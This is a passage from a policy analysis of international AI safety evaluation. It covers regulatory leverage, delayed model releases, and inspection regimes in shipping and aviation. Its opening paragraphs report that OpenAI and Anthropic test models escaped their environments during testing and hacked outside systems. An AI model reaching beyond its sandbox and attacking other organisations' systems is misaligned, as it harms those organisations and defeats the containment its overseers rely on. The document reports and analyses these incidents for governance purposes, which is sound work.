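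The OpenAI case concerns the July attack on Hugging Face. In the other case, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, its officials said they were talking to both companies, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. At the start of September, it emerged that OpenAI's models had also targeted a German website.

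The companies first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had hit any organisations in the EU. It says that on 9 October it convened a special meeting of its scientific panel about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

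Both incidents happened during testing, so the companies can point to the exemption for testing in Article 2(8). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the attack on Hugging Face did happen in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a trial that a company conducts to gather data about a system, and an accident does not fit that definition well.

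The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including the testing that OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain how it interprets the exemption, and he wants the law updated if the exemption covers models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent has left a controlled environment and started operating in the real world.

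Uuk's position is attractive as policy but would be hard to defend legally, because the exemption depends on whether the model was on the market at the time, and breaking into someone's server does not obviously count as entering the market. The Commission may have a better case if it concentrates on the companies' conduct. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If OpenAI or Anthropic later released the same models in Europe, the Commission could ask whether the company had dealt with the risks that these tests revealed, without claiming that the tests themselves took place on the EU market.

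The outcome will affect more than these two companies. If the exemption covers an escaped test model, a developer can do its most dangerous work before release, anywhere in the world, without any obligation to the EU. If it does not, European law applies to laboratories in San Francisco whenever an accident there harms somebody in Europe. A court will probably have to decide, and the Commission has not yet opened a case.

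### When it pays to stay out

If a developer must follow a market's rules to sell there, it may decide not to sell there, which puts much the same pressure on governments as a threat to relocate.

This example reuses the $900 million a year that strict testing costs the developer in the invented payback calculation, but the developer now stays where it is and chooses only whether to sell in the strict country. The first column of the table shows what it would earn there each year after all costs except compliance.

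| Earnings before compliance | Cost of compliance | Result if it sells | Result if it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8bn | $900m | $7.1bn gain | Nothing |
| $900m | $900m | Nothing | Nothing |
| $600m | $900m | $300m loss | Nothing |

Withholding the product would cost the developer $7.1 billion a year in the large market and save it $300 million a year in the small one. The rule and the cost of compliance are the same in both, so a government with a large market can set stricter rules than one with a small market before the developer withholds the product. Ministers in the $8 billion market also have good reason to think a threat to withdraw is a bluff, while those in the $600 million market do not. Countries that shared one set of tests would have more leverage together, which is part of the case for joint evaluation.

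Companies report revenue for a single country more often than earnings. If the developer keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after its other costs, it needs $3 billion of annual sales to cover $900 million in compliance costs. At that margin, it would lose $300 million a year by serving a market with $2 billion of sales.

The developer could also sell some of its models and withhold the rest. The $900 million covers three models at $300 million each. Suppose that in the small market the best model would earn $500 million and the other two a combined $100 million. The developer would make $200 million by testing and selling only the best model, but lose $300 million by testing and selling all three. The company would stay in the country, but customers there would have fewer models to choose from. This may be the most likely result of strict rules in a mid-sized market, and the hardest for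 a minister to notice.

The calculation leaves out some reasons to stay in an unprofitable market. A rival may take the customers and be hard to dislodge later, and the market may grow. It also leaves out a reason to leave a profitable one. Complying in one country makes it easier for other countries to demand the same, so a developer might give up its profit in that country to discourage the others.

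Withholding a model also improves safety less than it appears to. If a company keeps a model with dangerous cyber skills out of France, French hospitals still face nearly the same risk of attack from abroad, and their security teams cannot use the model to find weaknesses first.

### GovAI's count of delayed models

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, has counted how often developers delay or withhold models. Its *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers compared when each model became available in the United States, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

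| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |

About nine in ten models reached the EU at the same time as the United States. Europeans also rarely had to wait for the top-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. One exception was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, whose web app reached the EU 71 days late, though European developers could use the model through the API from the first day. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

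GovAI found 68 cases of delay or withholding. The percentages imply about 41 in the EU and 26 in the UK, so a model that reached both markets late was probably counted twice. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation. Nine seemed to have another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready, and the remaining three were in neither group.

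Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, particularly where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text-only models, perhaps because faces and voices identify people easily.

Meta's record fits this explanation. In June 2024 it paused a plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish privacy regulator intervened. The following month it said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Meta has far more personal data from its own users than Anthropic does, so privacy law probably restricts it more often. It has also complained about European regulation more loudly than most, and withholding a model is a good way to draw attention to a complaint.

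The study found that developers withheld less from Britain than from the EU, even though Britain is a much smaller market and kept broadly the same data protection law after leaving the EU. Market size does not explain this difference. GovAI thinks the likely reason is that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Uncertainty may therefore have delayed more models than strictness did. If so, a government could reduce delays by answering companies' questions sooner, without lowering its standards.

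### What the study can and cannot tell about safety rules

Euronews (2026) reports that global technology companies increasingly cite EU regulation when they delay products, most often the AI Act, data protection rules and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest online platforms. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any of the models in its dataset. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers treated this finding cautiously. The Act's duties for general-purpose models covered only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring them.

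Delays had become less common, and in the first five months of 2026, when the AI Act's duties already applied to new models, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of safety rules tied to sales. GovAI suggests that delays became less common because the companies had become more commercial, with better compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had made the privacy rules clearer.

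Some models, including Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, went only to selected organisations in those months. GovAI also mentions the June export controls on Anthropic's models, and concludes that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

The study is weakest on causes. Researchers who rely on public sources mostly see the reasons companies chose to give, and a company with a late product has an incentive to blame the regulator. OpenAI's evidence on copyright raised the same difficulty. Some of the 56 cases could therefore belong with the nine. The opposite error is also possible, since a company may cite "product readiness" rather than admit that its lawyers were worried about its training data. The contrast between the EU and the UK is more reliable because it depends on release dates rather than explanations.

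Counting releases also gives a minor update the same weight as a flagship model. It misses models that companies changed for Europe and launched on time, and models they decided not to build. All four companies are American, so the study cannot show how Chinese developers or smaller European ones behave.

The Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026, and the study ends too early to show how they react to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far answered the Commission's requests. Doing so is much easier than paying a fine or handing over a model's weights, so their behaviour after a formal investigation opens will be better evidence. If their next few models are released in London on the same day as in New York but months later in Paris, and no dispute about personal data explains the delay, the AI Act will be the most likely cause.

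## What joint evaluation is and how it could remove the gain from moving

A country with a small market may lose a product by demanding an expensive test for it. If several such countries shared one test, they would have more leverage, and a developer would have less reason to move from one of them to another.

Developers could gain less by moving to another jurisdiction if governments co-operate on safety evaluation. How much less depends on what the governments share. Joint evaluation is one of five degrees of co-operation, in which two or more governments' institutes design, run or interpret a test together.

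### Five degrees of co-operation

In the loosest form of co-operation, institutes share only methods. They agree on what to ask a model, what tools to give it and how to score its answers, but each chooses which models to test and can keep the results private. A developer that has prepared for one institute's test then needs less work to prepare for another's, which slightly weakens the premise that strict rules are expensive.

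Governments can also share results. If British testers find that a model can break into company networks, they tell their counterparts abroad, who can warn local hospitals and banks. Everyone's risk then depends less on the country with the weakest rules, because other governments can prepare. A government that has seen the evidence may also be less willing to relax its own rules.

Running tests together requires more trust, but it can also build trust. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines three joint exercises by the International Network, records separately whether each institute had a say in the design and whether it ran the models itself. A government whose own staff ran the model knows how thorough the test was, whereas one that only received the report has to take its partners' word for it. In the game with a greater shared danger, two governments could settle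 on strict rules if each was confident that the other would. Joint testing can build that confidence, so it weakens the premise that governments will relax their rules to compete for the industry.

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's test in place of its own, which makes it cheaper for a developer to sell in several strict countries. Governments have good reason to insist that the tests be about equally demanding before they agree to this. If the tests are, a developer gains nothing by moving between participating countries.

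In the closest form of co-operation, member countries adopt the same market-access rule. Each bars developers from selling a model there until it has passed a common test, wherever it was trained. This makes it harder for developers to avoid rules by moving.

The table applies each degree to a developer that spends $900 million a year on testing because its country regulates models trained there. Moving its training to a country with no testing law would cost $1 billion.

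| Degree | Premise it weakens most | Yearly saving if the developer moves its training |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Strict rules cost developers money and time | $900m, or a little less if testing gets cheaper |
| Shared results | The weakest rules set the risk for everyone | $900m |
| Tests run together | Governments weaken their rules to compete | $900m |
| Mutual recognition | Strict rules cost developers money and time | $900m, unless the new country requires an equally costly test |
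| Common test before sale | Developers can avoid rules by moving | None, as long as it sells to members |

### A test result needs a law behind it

Suppose the developer moves its training, and the safety institutes in its old and new host countries use the same methods and exchange results. They test the next model together, find that it can plan an attack on a power grid, and write to the company. But the new host has no law that requires a company to fix such a problem, and the old country's rule covers only models trained there. The developer can release the model anyway. It still saves $900 million a year and recovers the cost of moving in 1.1 years, as it would without the institutes. Even if shared methods had cut the cost of testing by a third, to $600 million a year, the developer would recover the cost of moving in about 1.7 years.

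The developer might fix the problem voluntarily, because it cares about safety or because the institutes publish their findings and customers complain. But a company that responds to such pressure probably had less interest in escaping the rules.

The old country could also ban the sale of any model that the joint test finds dangerous, wherever the developer trained it. Moving would then no longer free a company from the rule, because it would have to address the finding to keep its customers there. The joint test would give the old country evidence for enforcing the ban, which it might struggle to get by itself once the developer has gone abroad.

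Of the three bodies in London, Washington and Brussels, only the EU AI Office has the statutory power to act in this way. A warning from UK AISI could prompt the Commission to evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, ask the developer to withdraw it. But a developer that expects UK AISI to pass bad results to the Commission might stop giving UK AISI access to its unreleased models.

### Pooling three small markets

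Imagine three countries like the small market in the earlier example, where the developer earned $600 million a year before compliance costs. The developer has three models, and each earns $200 million a year per country. Every country requires its own tests, which cost $300 million a year per model. The developer would lose $300 million a year in each country, so it withholds its models from all three.

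The three governments then agree to recognise one set of tests. Complying costs the developer $900 million a year and gives it access to markets where it earns $1.8 billion. The developer complies and nets $900 million, although no country has lowered its standards or become a bigger market. The other rows use different figures.

| Arrangement | Earnings before compliance | Cost of testing | Result if it sells |
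|---|---|---|---|
| Three countries, separate tests | $1.8bn | $2.7bn | $900m loss |
| Three countries, one recognised set of tests | $1.8bn | $900m | $900m gain |
| Two countries, one recognised set | $1.2bn | $900m | $300m gain |
| Three countries, one recognised set plus $350m of local tests in each | $1.8bn | $1.95bn | $150m loss |
| Three countries, a common set so thorough that it costs $2bn | $1.8bn | $2bn | $200m loss |
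| Three countries worth only $250m each, one recognised set | $750m | $900m | $150m loss |

Recognition works only if testing costs less in total than the developer earns across all the member countries. Each of the three governments could add its own tests costing up to $300 million before the developer left. Very small countries would need many partners. If each were worth $50 million a year to the developer, 19 would have to join to make one $900 million set of tests worthwhile.

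The result also depends on how earnings are spread across the models. In an earlier version of the example, the best model earned $500 million in each country and the other two earned $100 million combined. The best model's earnings would then cover a separate $300 million test in every country, even if no country recognised another's tests. Testing the two weaker models would cost $600 million, so the developer would offer them only if at least seven countries recognised the same tests.

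The calculation may exaggerate the benefit of pooling, because part of the $900 million is the cost of delay, which a developer would bear only once if it took all three countries' tests at the same time. If delay accounted for $500 million, the three sets of tests would cost $1.7 billion instead of $2.7 billion. The developer would then make a small profit by selling in all three countries, even if none of them recognised the others' tests.

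Pooling also reduces what a government can gain by dropping its rule alone. If one of the three members does so, the developer still has to spend $900 million to sell in the other two, where it earns $1.2 billion. That government has saved the developer nothing, so it has little to offer in return for jobs or investment. But if a second member leaves, the developer will give up the last strict country and stop testing. It will then make $1.2 billion a year instead of $900 million, so it has a reason to lobby two governments at once. In a larger group, more members would have to leave before the developer stopped testing. With ten such countries, nine would have to leave.

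### Why evaluations are a sensible thing to share

International co-operation is slow and expensive, so governments need a way to decide where it is worthwhile. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) compares nine areas of AI policy using four factors: whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can exploit differences in rules, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national systems need to work together.

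The paper finds strong benefits from international co-operation in model evaluations, oversight of computing providers, incident monitoring, risk management and content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from). The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and reducing bias. According to *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the paper's publishers, governments should handle these four areas nationally or with less international involvement.

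Model evaluation does well on all four factors. Uneven capacity may be the most pressing, because very few people can do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI, in a handful of non-profit organisations and government institutes. UK AISI has £66 million a year, and its American counterpart has far less. Most countries could not build an equivalent institute quickly even if they had the money, so they can either use someone else's tests or have none.

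Governments may still not agree on an area with a high score, and agreement may not solve the problems that companies complain about most. GovAI found that data protection law was the main regulatory reason for delayed models in Europe, and a common safety test would have done little about those delays. Privacy is also one of the areas in which Dennis and colleagues see less to gain from co-operation.

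### Taking the choice of evaluator away from developers

A developer that can pick its own evaluator can find a lenient one without moving abroad. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain how this could ruin a licensing scheme. Suppose a developer needs a pass from only one accredited evaluator before it can release a model. A pass from a lenient evaluator is as useful as one from a strict evaluator, so the lenient ones get more customers. Evaluators learn to read ambiguous results favourably. As they report fewer problems, investing in better tests seems less necessary. Governments writing their own rules can then copy the least demanding standard in use.

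Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose an international consortium of developers and independent evaluators to manage the process:

1. A developer applies to the consortium before it trains a model.
2. The consortium decides, mainly from the amount of computing power involved, whether the model is at the frontier or a step behind it.
3. It assigns each kind of risk to an evaluator that it has accredited for that risk, at a fixed price.
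4. Each evaluator writes a report and recommends that the consortium approve or reject the model.
5. If an evaluator finds a dangerous capability that nobody expected, the consortium warns the others and helps to organise a response, such as a joint pause by developers.

Evaluators would keep attacking a frontier model throughout its training to look for surprises. They would test models just behind the frontier with methods that had already worked on earlier models, so that scarce experts could concentrate on the frontier.

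The plan needs substantial legal support. Fixed prices could breach US antitrust law unless the authorities made an exception, and the consortium would need legal authority to accredit evaluators. Few evaluators were available to accredit. The paper lists six outside organisations as of September 2023 and describes only one, the RAND Corporation, as having a strong record of objective research. The others had close ties to the developers whose models they tested. The paper suggests keeping evaluators anonymous so that they would not fear losing work, but concedes that this might not be realistic in such a close-knit field.

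A more basic difficulty is that developers would belong to the body that sets the standards, which would attract the same suspicion as banks or airlines helping to choose their own inspectors. If a government made the consortium's tests compulsory, that could largely stop developers from shopping for an evaluator, but they could still move to a country where the tests were optional. This leaves open the possibility of a race to the bottom between countries, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues also worry about.

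### Certifying countries and restricting trade with the rest

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models, following the way governments oversee aviation and shipping. To earn a certificate, a country would need to write minimum standards into law and be able to enforce them.

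Certified countries would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to them. National regulators would still deal with the companies in their own territory, which should make it easier for governments to protect their developers' secrets. Countries without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

As an illustration, Trager and colleagues suggest that each country should license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The threshold for models is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers would have to submit their plans before training began, and data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. The system would therefore cover models that a company never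 sold, which a test before sale would miss.

Trade restrictions often fail because each government would like another to impose them. Trager and colleagues suggest making the restrictions a condition of certification, so that every member has them in its own law. The restrictions then apply by default, and governments have to make a political effort to avoid imposing them.

In the payoff table where companies can move, a country gets 4 by being lax when the other is strict, but only 3 by being strict too. A trade penalty of more than one point would therefore make strict rules the better choice. But if both countries are lax, neither imposes the penalty, and each still does better by staying lax, so some countries have to adopt strict rules first. Trager and colleagues recommend starting with a small group if necessary, but they admit that if a key market left, others could follow one after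 another.

Their plan also assumes that the leading AI countries will have already started to regulate, probably through a mix of licensing and liability. Three years later, the United States still has no federal licensing for frontier models, so a group of certified countries would have to impose trade restrictions on the country that supplies most of their frontier models. Europe would find that very difficult, as its alarm over two weeks without Anthropic's models showed.

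Software is another problem because a customer in a certified country can use a model on a foreign server without importing anything in the ordinary sense, whereas a customs officer can stop a shipment of chips at a port. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control and that export rules would have to adapt.

### What governments proposed in November 2026

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France launched on 9 November 2026, is much less demanding. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that might hold testing tools and results. They also recognise that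 the International Network could help make results comparable.

Most of this is sharing methods and results. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This allows one country to recognise another's standards but does not require it to. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A company could probably sign that without changing anything. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French campaign group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

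The number of signatories grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. By 23 November President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

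Macron also argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to enter a market. The declaration would then carry a penalty, because a company that refused would be kept out of the market, much as it would be if it failed a common test required before sale. But the principles are so loosely worded that a regulator would struggle to show that a company had broken them. Governments would first have to agree on a test and a passing score.

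UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader appeal on 23 November at an AI safety summit in Barbados. He asked countries to begin work on a risk management framework that would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do this alone. He wants them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier models and common methods "to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

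Guterres did not say what would happen to a developer that failed a test or a country that ignored the framework. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, so it may give the idea some support.

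One advantage of the UN over a smaller club is that it includes the countries with the least leverage. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that buyers of a model should be able to shut off access to it in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer that disliked the condition could stop selling there and lose little revenue. It would have more to lose if dozens of small countries imposed the same condition together.

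### Recognition between London, Washington and Brussels

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal for mutual recognition between UK AISI, CAISSI and the EU AI Office. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries' AI policies, does include mutual recognition of certification among its criteria. For example, it checks whether a country's accreditation body, which vets testing laboratories and certifiers, has joined one of two international recognition arrangements. These arrangements cover many industries, so a country can meet the criterion without accepting a foreign test of a frontier model.

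The three bodies would also have little to offer one another. Mutual recognition spares a company a second compulsory test, but only the EU requires one, and it lets developers do the testing themselves.

Recognition could still work in one direction. The Commission might accept an evaluation by UK AISI as evidence that a developer had met part of its duty to test a model. Developers would save some work and have a stronger reason to give UK AISI early access. Accepting American tests would be harder, because some take place in classified settings and the Commission would have to trust results it could not examine. The Commission would also need to be sure that a voluntary evaluation was as thorough as one it could have ordered.

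### Whose standard the group adopts

A group that decides by consensus can adopt only what its least willing member will accept. The careful wording of the Paris Call suggests that this happens in practice. If the United States joined a common testing scheme, it would be represented by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose mandate includes resisting foreign rules it considers burdensome.

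Mutual recognition without a common minimum could be worse than no recognition. Suppose three countries' tests cost $900 million, $600 million and $300 million a year, and the cheaper tests cost less because they check less. If each country accepts the others' results, the developer takes the $300 million tests and sells in all three countries. It saves $600 million a year compared with the strictest tests and moves only its testing. Europe's regulatory sandboxes carry the same risk.

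The remedy is to agree on a minimum and check that members keep to it. Trager and colleagues mention the International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs schemes for testing electrical products. Its testing bodies review one another's work, and countries may not repeat a test that another member has done. AI institutes could adopt the peer reviews without the ban on extra tests, so that a stricter country could add its own. In the pooled example, each of the three countries could afford to add $300 million of its own tests.

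Even a minimum common test would be hard to write, because governments must first agree on which models need it, and they define those models very differently. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the twenty jurisdictions cover similar subjects but differ on almost everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, fifteen do so by describing it or naming the kind of content it produces. The other two, the EU and South Korea, use a property of the model together with a numerical threshold. A model could therefore need the common test in the EU but fall outside the definition in another participating country.

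How much a weak standard matters depends on what it replaces. For Britain, even a modest compulsory test would be an improvement. The EU already has stronger powers than most groups of countries would agree to, so it would lose by giving them up. It could join safely only if the common test added to its own law instead of replacing it.

### One mistake, repeated everywhere

Separate tests are wasteful, but they give governments several chances to notice a problem. Suppose each institute has a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous capability. If three institutes test the model independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.1 per cent. If only one tests the model and the other two accept its result, the chance is 10 per cent, and a miss lets the model into all three countries.

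Separate tests also produce more false alarms. If each institute has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a safe model, the chance that at least one of three does so is about 14 per cent. This gives developers good reason to prefer a single test, and governments that want useful products on sale may agree.

The figure of 0.1 per cent is too optimistic for real institutes, because their mistakes would not be independent. The institutes read the same research and increasingly use the same methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the field has only a few hundred specialists, so if one team does not think to look for a capability, the others may well miss it too. Sharing methods therefore removes some of the protection that separate tests give, long before governments recognise one another's results.

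A group could pay for a second, deliberately different test. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue for spreading the work among several evaluators for this reason, and call diversity and redundancy the most powerful tools available while the science is so uncertain. In the pooled example, a full second set of tests would raise the bill to $1.8 billion, which equals what the developer earns in the three countries. If a fourth country joined, earnings would rise to $2.4 billion, $600 million more than the bill. Repeating only the most important tests, such as those that check whether a model can help with biological weapons, would cost less.

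### What passing a test would mean

A law that acts on test results needs a definition of passing, and current tests do not provide a very good one. If evaluators get a model to write a working cyberattack, they have shown that it can. If they try for three weeks and fail, the model may be incapable, or they may have used the wrong prompts or given it poor tools, in which case someone else might succeed a month after release.

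The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* reports on a joint exercise by the Network that compared models' output in several languages and tested one model's cyber skills. It warns readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether any of the systems is safe. That caution is appropriate for research, but it means a government could not use such results to let a model onto the market.

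This is a strong objection to a certificate of safety, but a much weaker one to compulsory testing. A law can attach consequences to what evaluators find without treating a lack of findings as proof of safety. For instance, it could require a developer to strengthen its safeguards if testers get past them within a set number of hours, and to have the model tested again whenever the developer gives it new tools. The developer would still be responsible for problems the testers missed. If passing protected it from lawsuits, it would have less reason to look for those problems itself.

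### Countries and models outside the group

A common test before sale does little to constrain a developer that does not need customers in member countries. A company could train and sell only in non-member countries and never take the test. It would save $900 million a year but give up $1.8 billion of earnings in the three pooled markets, so few commercial developers would choose this. A company might choose it if it had a large protected market at home or a government that pays for its models. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also expected distrust between East and West to make it difficult for Western countries to evaluate Chinese developers.

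Trager's restrictions on chip exports would put more pressure on such companies than losing customers would. They would also give the excluded country a stronger incentive to make its own chips, and once it did, the group would have less influence over it.

Open-weight models are even harder to control, because people in member countries can download them even if the developer never took the common test. Members could ban their cloud providers and businesses from using untested models, but the ban would affect law-abiding customers much more than criminals.

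In 2026, UK AISI estimated that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, which gives a rough idea of how much time a common test could gain. Suppose a developer finishes a closed model with dangerous new cyber skills in January and holds it back because of the group's test. By that estimate, an open-weight model with similar skills might appear between May and August. Governments and software companies would have a few months to fix the weaknesses that such models can find.

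If defenders can use the model only after a three-month test, they have it for one to four months before an open-weight equivalent arrives. The estimate covers only cyber skills, and the delay might slow open-weight developers too if they learn from the output of released models. But the gap has been shrinking, so if a group took years to agree on a common test, there might be little time left to gain. Sharing results may be more useful for open-weight models, because institutes can download them on the day of release and warn one another about what they find.

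## Shared inspection in shipping, aviation and medicines

A common safety test would be new for frontier AI, but governments have shared inspections of ships, aircraft and medicines for years. In all three industries, products cross borders and no country has enough inspectors to check everything itself. Port authorities share methods and results, and aviation authorities accept much of one another's work. Medicines regulators in the US and the EU accept each other's factory inspections, but when a group of regulators reviews cancer drugs together, each regulator still makes its own decision on each drug.

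### Ships under lenient flags

Of the three industries, shipping has the closest parallel to jurisdiction shopping in AI. Every merchant ship has a flag state, the country that registers it. The flag state's law applies on board, and its government is supposed to make sure the ship is safe. But a shipowner in Athens can register a ship in a country the ship will never visit, and some countries have attracted owners with low taxes and light supervision. Critics call these registrations flags of convenience. The registry collects a fee, but if the ship spills oil, the spill is likely to be off another country's coast.

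The remedy depends on ports. A ship that enters a foreign port comes under that country's authority, so local inspectors can board it whatever its flag. European maritime authorities agreed to do this jointly in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding of 1982 (the Paris MoU). It now has 28 members, including Canada, although Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022. Inspectors apply international treaties on matters such as fire safety and seafarers' working conditions. The procedure has four steps:

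1. A shared database, which the European Maritime Safety Agency maintains, helps inspectors choose the ships most likely to be unsafe.
2. Inspectors board the ship and record any deficiencies.
3. If a deficiency is serious, they detain the ship until the owner fixes it or arranges for repairs at a named yard.
4. Members refuse a ship access to their ports if inspectors have detained it repeatedly, if it sails while under detention, or if it never reaches the repair yard.

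Members of the Paris MoU carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, according to its *Port State Control* (2026). They found deficiencies in 9,879 of these inspections, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans. Of the 45 bans issued from 2023 to 2025, 33 followed repeated detentions.

The members also rank flags by their ships' records over three years. They treat a detention rate of 7 per cent as the yardstick and ask whether a flag's record differs from it by more than chance would explain. For a flag with *N* inspections, the two limits are:

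0.07 × *N* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93))

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list. The rest go on the grey list.

| Flag, 2023–2025 | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | Lower limit | Upper limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | 67 | 96 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 408 | 476 | White |
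| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 | 433 | White |
| Sierra Leone | 172 | 10 | 5.8% | 6 | 18 | Grey |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 4 | 15 | Black |

Panama and Sierra Leone have almost the same detention rate, but Panama has had many more inspections, so it is more certain that Panama's true rate is below 7 per cent.

Panama and Liberia, two of the best-known flags of convenience, are both on the white list. A ship can qualify as low-risk, and so face fewer inspections, only if its flag is on that list and has passed through an international audit. This gives registries a commercial reason to turn away bad ships instead of lowering their standards to attract them. The list's threshold is generous, though, since Panama is on it with a detention rate well above the 2025 average of 4.18 per cent.

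Flag states often leave the technical checks to private surveyors, so an owner can also shop for a lenient surveyor. The Paris MoU ranks these companies too. Over three years, 26 of 18,350 inspections involving the Norwegian company DNV led inspectors to detain a ship for faults they blamed partly on the surveyor. For the Bulgarian Register of Shipping, the figure was 11 of 273. A similar public record of AI evaluators would make lenient ones easier to spot.

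It is harder to tell whether port inspections have made shipping safer. The detention rate fell from 3.87 per cent in 2016 to 2.99 per cent in 2019, then rose to 4.18 per cent in 2025. The members worry that the rise means standards are slipping, but detentions also rise when inspectors get better at finding bad ships. Accidents are a better measure. Researchers who combined almost 184,000 inspections with accident records could measure an effect of inspections on the probability of very serious accidents, but not of lesser ones. Related research found that poor co-ordination and a lack of trust between regional schemes led inspectors to board the same ship several times in a short period, with little extra benefit.

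Authorities in Asia and the Pacific run a similar scheme, the Tokyo MoU, which carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025. The accident rate has fallen, but the scheme's annual report, summarised in *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, goes too far in treating this as proof that the inspections work, because ships and navigation equipment have improved for other reasons. In the same report, the Tokyo MoU also complains that the number of under-performing ships has risen for three years.

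More than 70 per cent of the vessels in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected that year, according to research reported by TradeWinds. The researchers thought that predicting risk better could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss.

The scheme mainly fails to catch ships that never call at a member's port. Some sail past the coast under false flags with fraudulent certificates, and port inspectors never get to board them. Open-weight models can escape market-access rules in much the same way.

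### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

Airlines in Europe cannot fly a new Boeing model until the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has approved the design. Certifying a large airliner typically takes several years, and doing all the work twice would use up the time of scarce specialists. Under a 2008 agreement between the US and the EU, the authority in the manufacturer's home territory therefore takes the lead. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leads for a Boeing, and EASA then validates the result, accepting many of the FAA's findings and concentrating on new features and differences between the two sets of rules. The roles are reversed for an Airbus.

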